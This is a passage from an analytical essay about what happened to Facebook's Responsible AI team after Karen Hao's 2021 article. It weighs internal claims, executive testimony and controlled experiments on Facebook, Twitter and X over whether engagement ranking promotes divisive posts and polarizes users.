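Walk proposed giving the Responsible AI team an annual budget of company revenue to "spend" on changes it thought worthwhile, without having to defend every loss. With a hypothetical budget of $10 million, the team could launch a ranking change that cost $4 million and still have $6 million left. Walk recognized that other teams might make up the lost revenue in harmful ways, or decide that responsibility was no longer their job. But his proposal deals more directly with the obstacle Hao described than better fairness measurements could, because it would let a team lower engagement without first winning an argument about growth.

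### The team after March 2021

Quiñonero announced in June 2021 that he was leaving Facebook, and he left later that year. Paul (2021), in *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*, quoted him as saying that he wanted to put his family first and take on the work at home so that his wife could study and work. He had no new job and planned to spend three months mostly off the internet. He thanked Facebook's AI leadership and said that Responsible AI had become one of the core groups in its organization. Schroepfer wrote him a warm farewell. The departure came soon after the article, but nothing in these statements connects the two.

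The Responsible AI team lost its central position in June 2022, when Meta (2022), as Facebook's parent company was by then called, moved it into the Social Impact team and handed much of the company's other AI work to product groups. Andrew Bosworth, who had succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer, said a centralized organization had made it hard to integrate AI as deeply as the company hoped. His explanation was close to the spokesperson's 2021 defense of distributed work and went against Schroepfer's case for central teams, but it doesn't show that the spokesperson had described Facebook accurately in 2021. Microsoft had also moved AI groups closer to its products, so the change need not reflect hostility to this team.

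That September, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in the company's products, as Fortune (2022) reported. That team had about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers and was separate from the Responsible AI team. Fortune (2023) noted this distinction and quoted Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, who said that his field "continues to be a priority at Meta".

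By October 2023 the Responsible AI team had shrunk to an estimated 25 people from a peak of nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly machine-written summary of reporting by Insider. One person at Meta described the team's work as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, the former head of Meta's AI group, said the turn toward compliance came in 2022 and called it reasonable. These remarks fit Hao's belief that regulation drove the company's priorities, but they describe the team four or five years after the meeting she wrote about. The team had also published more than 20 "system cards", which publicly explain the AI that recommends content on Facebook and Instagram, but publishing them did not give the team the power to change those systems.

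Meta broke up the team in November 2023. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that most of its members would join the generative AI group that the company had formed that February. Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested possible explanations to TechTarget, including that the team had contributed too little to revenue and that Meta was redistributing its people strategically. The first would support Hao's broader argument that such work survives only while it suits the business. If the second is right, the team's members might have had more influence inside a product group than they had outside one. Neither explanation would show why Zuckerberg turned to AI bias in September 2018.

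## Whether Facebook's ranking systems polarize people

Hao's criticism of the Responsible AI team rested on a belief about Facebook's products. If ranking posts by engagement did no harm, it would hardly matter that the team left the subject alone. Facebook's executives disputed that belief, but the two sides often argued past each other, because they ran together three claims:

- Engagement ranking favors inflammatory posts.
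- Exposure to such ranking makes users more polarized.
- Facebook is a root cause of polarization in the country as a whole.

Ranking could fill a feed with angry posts without changing readers' opinions. It could also make readers slightly more hostile while television and the political parties caused most of the hostility. The word "polarization" can mean either disagreement over issues or hostility toward people on the other political side, which is called affective polarization.

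### The article's evidence

Hao's best evidence that ranking favors inflammatory posts was the chart in Zuckerberg's 2018 note, which shows engagement rising as posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules. Zuckerberg attributed this to human nature and Hao to the algorithms, but both contribute. Suppose 2 percent of viewers comment on an ordinary post and 4 percent comment on a borderline one. If Facebook shows each post to 1,000 people, they get 20 and 40 comments. A ranking model that has learned this pattern will place the borderline post higher, so perhaps 3,000 people see it and it gets 120 comments. The model has then widened the gap that people's habits created from 20 comments to 100.

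Zuckerberg's second chart showed his plan for borderline posts, with engagement falling as posts got closer to breaking Facebook's rules. He could promise this drop only because Facebook's systems strongly influenced how far such posts spread.

The 2016 finding that recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of joins to extremist groups concerns group recommendations, not the order of posts in the feed. Hao traced most of these joins to two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The figure shows that Facebook was promoting extremist groups, but it lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If the same tools also accounted for 64 percent of joins to gardening groups, they were not favoring extremist ones. The figure also did not measure whether people's opinions changed after they joined.

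Hao relied mainly on the former AI researcher for evidence of the effect on users. He said his team had conducted "study after study" showing that models that maximize engagement increase polarization. The team could track how strongly users agreed or disagreed on an issue, what they liked to engage with and how their positions changed. Whatever the issue, he said, the models learned to feed people more extreme views, and "over time they measurably become more polarized".

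The researcher's account is direct testimony about users, but Hao gave no sample sizes and described no comparison group. Someone who is becoming more interested in politics may click on more extreme posts and also adopt more extreme views, whatever the model does. The researcher was also describing users' positions on issues, so his account does not show whether they came to dislike their opponents more.

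The task force that called some of its own proposals "antigrowth" had a similar limitation. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, formed it in 2017, and by Hao's account it found only a correlation between maximizing engagement and polarization. In 2021, Cox presented the company's case that the public had blamed Facebook unfairly.

### The company's case

On March 12, 2021, LeCun wrote on Twitter that increased polarization was "a uniquely American phenomenon" that had started before Facebook existed. He wrote that polarization had fallen in many other countries over the past decade, "and they use FB just as much". The Next Web replied by bringing up the history of war, which missed his point.

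Good research supported LeCun's argument. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, a 2020 paper by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, compared surveys from nine wealthy democracies over four decades. It measured how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward other parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States the gap grew from about 27 points in 1978 to about 46 in 2016, the largest rise of the nine. It grew more slowly in three countries and fell in five. "Uniquely American" was therefore an exaggeration, but the rest of LeCun's argument holds up.

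The American trend began decades before Facebook, so Facebook cannot have started it. If Facebook were enough to polarize a country by itself, the gap should have grown wherever people used it heavily. A smaller contribution is harder to rule out, because other changes can offset it. If they narrowed the gap in some country by 5 points while Facebook widened it by 2, the surveys would show a fall of 3. Facebook could also do more harm in a country that already has two hostile parties and partisan television. LeCun's argument is a good one against the claim that Facebook is a root cause, but it barely addresses what ranking does to individual users. Hao had made the more modest claim that Facebook's recommendation models were "contributing to increasingly fractured political discourse".

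Some evidence also supports LeCun's view of what is to blame. The Conversation's *Don’t be too quick to blame social media for America’s polarization* describes a study by Homa Hosseinmardi, of the Annenberg School for Communication, which suggests that television does more than the web to divide Americans into partisan audiences. But the study concerned what people watch and read, and people can hate the other party without watching only one side's news.

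Cox and Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's vice president of research, made the argument at greater length in an internal paper, "What We Know About Polarization". BuzzFeed News obtained the paper and reported that they had posted it for employees early in the week and discussed it in a webinar that Thursday. The webinar was apparently on March 11, the day Hao's article came out, since VentureBeat gave that date for the meeting. Cox and Raychoudhury had therefore finished the paper before the article appeared, and were answering a criticism that Facebook had faced for years, which they called "an albatross public narrative for the company".

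They concluded that research could not clearly identify social media as a root cause of polarization, and that Facebook had much more to learn about its effects. At the webinar, Pablo Barberá, a Facebook research scientist, attributed four decades of American polarization to inequality, racial divisions, disagreements among politicians and partisan news outlets. He also argued that disagreement over issues can be healthy, because increasing polarization had often led to major changes such as the extension of civil rights and voting rights. That is a fair reason to distinguish the two kinds of polarization, though few of Facebook's critics were objecting to disagreement about policy.

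Daniel Kreiss, who studies technology and politics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told BuzzFeed News that the paper was "generally in line with the state of the research literature". But he said the research it cited did not refute the idea that Facebook contributes to polarization, and he warned that the company's research always runs alongside its business interests. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook called the paper "corporate gaslighting disguised as a research brief". The former employee said that polarization having other causes did not make Facebook any less likely to be one of them, and that Cox and Raychoudhury had ignored the company's own research, especially on Facebook Groups.

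Both objections are sound. BuzzFeed News found no internal data in the paper, although one departing employee had written in August 2020 that Facebook had known for over a year how quickly its recommendations could lead people to conspiracy theories. Cox nonetheless told the webinar that groups were "on balance a positive, depolarizing force". Liz Bourgeois, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that several teams were working on polarization and that much of the peer-reviewed research contradicted the company's critics. She called it a mischaracterization to suggest that Facebook did not acknowledge its role in the causes of polarization. This is a partial concession and comes close to Kreiss's position.

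One employee asked at the webinar whether Facebook was like a tobacco company that funds research to show its products are harmless. The question was about the studies of polarization in the paper, though VentureBeat later described it as a question about funding for AI research. Facebook's leaders answered that the company had not funded most of the studies. BuzzFeed News counted 13 papers and other writings and found that Facebook had collaborated on at least two, so the answer was correct but incomplete. The paper's conclusion also cited the columnist David Brooks, whose nonprofit project had received money from Facebook.

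Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from the autumn of 2021, repeated the comparison between countries to rebut the idea that Facebook was the "chief cause" of polarization. It added that polarizing posts also circulate on messaging services without ranking, such as WhatsApp. This is true and shows that people will share such posts without an algorithm's help, but not how many more people see them with that help.

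Farrell (2024) explained in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* that he and Cosma Shalizi had also written an article against blaming engagement-maximizing algorithms for everything wrong with social media and American democracy. Their colleague Nate Matias objected forcefully. LeCun (2022) sounded less certain than he had in 2021. After reading a survey of the academic debate, he wrote that "it's complicated", that studies reach opposite conclusions and that the common narrative is probably wrong.

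### Zuckerberg's answer to Dingell

On March 25, 2021, two weeks after Hao's article appeared, Zuckerberg testified by video before two House subcommittees. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, quoted the "study after study" passage from "a recent investigative report". Ohlheiser (2021) identified the report as Hao's in *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem*. Dingell then turned to the 2018 note and asked whether Zuckerberg still maintained that the more likely a post is to violate Facebook's standards, the more engagement it will receive.

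She asked for a yes or no, but Zuckerberg gave neither. In the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023), he calls the issue "a nuanced topic" and complains of inaccurate statements about it earlier in the day. He said that people do not want to see misinformation or divisive content. He acknowledged that "people might be more likely to click on it in the short term", but said that it was bad for the business and that he ran the company for the next 10 or 20 years.

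His answer was closer to yes than no. A model that predicts clicks learns from the short-term behavior he described, unless engineers correct for it. His point about the long term is a reason for Facebook to make that correction. He did not respond to the researcher's claim that users became more polarized, and Dingell moved on without pressing him.

She asked instead about money, and Zuckerberg agreed that losing users or engagement was a leading risk to the company. He also agreed that ending recommendations of political groups probably would not reduce engagement much. He said Facebook had accepted a loss of engagement elsewhere by cutting the viewing of viral videos by about 50 million hours a day. When Dingell asked whether he would oppose a law giving regulators access to the algorithms, he said that more transparency was important but that the algorithms were hard to separate from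 people's private data. Robert Latta, a Republican, had Hao's article entered into the hearing record.

The committee kept the witnesses' written answers to follow-up questions in its files but did not print them in the record. Facebook also received written questions from the Senate, where Chris Coons, a Democrat, cited Hao's article after a hearing in April 2021. Meta (2023) replied on February 22, 2023, that it judged product teams on safety and the prevalence of objectionable content as well as engagement, and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

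Coons also asked whether Facebook had analyzed how "meaningful social interactions" correlated with engagement or growth. Facebook had rebuilt its feed around this measure in 2018 to favor posts from friends and family. Meta answered that the change had reduced time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and reported no correlation. The lost hours are good evidence that Facebook gave something up at least once. But time is only one kind of engagement, and people can spend less time on a site while commenting more angrily.

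### Which posts engagement ranking promotes

Facebook conceded part of this in a memo to staff, saying that after the 2018 change users were more likely to come across posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views. The company was bracing for a television interview with Frances Haugen, the former employee who had given internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal had reported from those documents that Facebook's researchers saw publishers and political parties shifting toward outrage because it drew the comments and reactions that the new formula rewarded.

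The best outside test of what engagement ranking promotes comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however their feed is ordered, so comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds to users' own choice of accounts.

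The tweets the algorithm chose expressed a good deal more anger. Milli and colleagues put the difference at 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings ordinarily vary, and at 0.75 among political tweets. Hostility toward the other political side was higher by 0.24. Readers also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17, but they were reacting to single tweets and the feeling might not have lasted.

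Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological set. Zuckerberg had told Dingell that people click on divisive posts they do not want to see. Milli and colleagues found much the same thing on Twitter, where the algorithm showed people such posts anyway. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell, but mostly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common.

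### Whether ranking changes users

Academics working with Meta ran the largest tests on Facebook during the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These users spent less time on the services and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrower experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. The researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization.

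These results are the best evidence Facebook has, and they came from its own platform. But in 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in the journal Science that the chronological-feed experiment overlapped with changes Facebook made around the election. Facebook was using emergency "break glass" measures, which by its own account limited the spread of some posts before anyone had reviewed them. Meta also confirmed that it had temporarily adjusted the feed by a measure of news quality to limit false claims about the election. The people who kept the ranked feed were therefore seeing an unusually cautious version of it, so the experiment may have understated the ordinary version's effects.

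Another possibility is that the damage remains after the algorithm is switched off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, without the company's involvement. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

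Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back. This is probably because people had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept seeing those activists' posts in the chronological feed. The two groups of users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. An experiment that only switches ranking off, as the one in 2020 did, could therefore miss an effect that ranking has already had.

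However, that explanation does not support the claim about hostility. Switching on X's algorithm changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by only 0.004 of a standard deviation. The ranking changed what some users thought about Ukraine and the investigations of Donald Trump, but it did not make them detectably more hostile to the other party.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect on hostility, by changing more precisely which posts people saw. Science published a revised version in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X, and a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted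 as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts down some people's feeds for a week and added more of them to other people's, while leaving the control groups' feeds unchanged. The study was completed by 1,256 people in the summer of 2024.

People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed toward the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of change nationally. The estimates are rough, since the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. Reducing hostile posts was also a drastic treatment, removing about 90% of those people would otherwise have seen.

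The two experiments on X are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the amount of hostility in a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week. Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, which differed in many ways. The ranked feed also had more entertainment and far fewer posts from news organizations. Ranking by engagement probably can make people more hostile, but nobody has yet shown that a platform's everyday ranking does so by a measurable amount.

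Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which suggests that engagement ranking may promote politics in general rather than hostility in particular. This fits poorly with the Twitter audit, though the participants were choosing among posts that X's algorithm had already picked, so the moderate ones may have been unusually engaging. Removing hostile posts caused no significant drop in likes, reposts or time on the site. If the same were true of Facebook, the 2017 task force overestimated how much engagement the company would lose by reducing polarization, and the company had less excuse for refusing to accept that loss.

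All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals for a few weeks or months. A person switched to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned which posts the ranked feed promotes, and still talks to friends who use it. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because of ranking, as Facebook's researchers believed, both groups in an experiment see those posts, so comparing the groups cannot detect the harm. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who left Facebook for a time in 2018 became less polarized, but those people also lost the friends, groups and news they had on the site. A proper test would change the ranking for entire communities and follow them for years, and only Facebook could run it.
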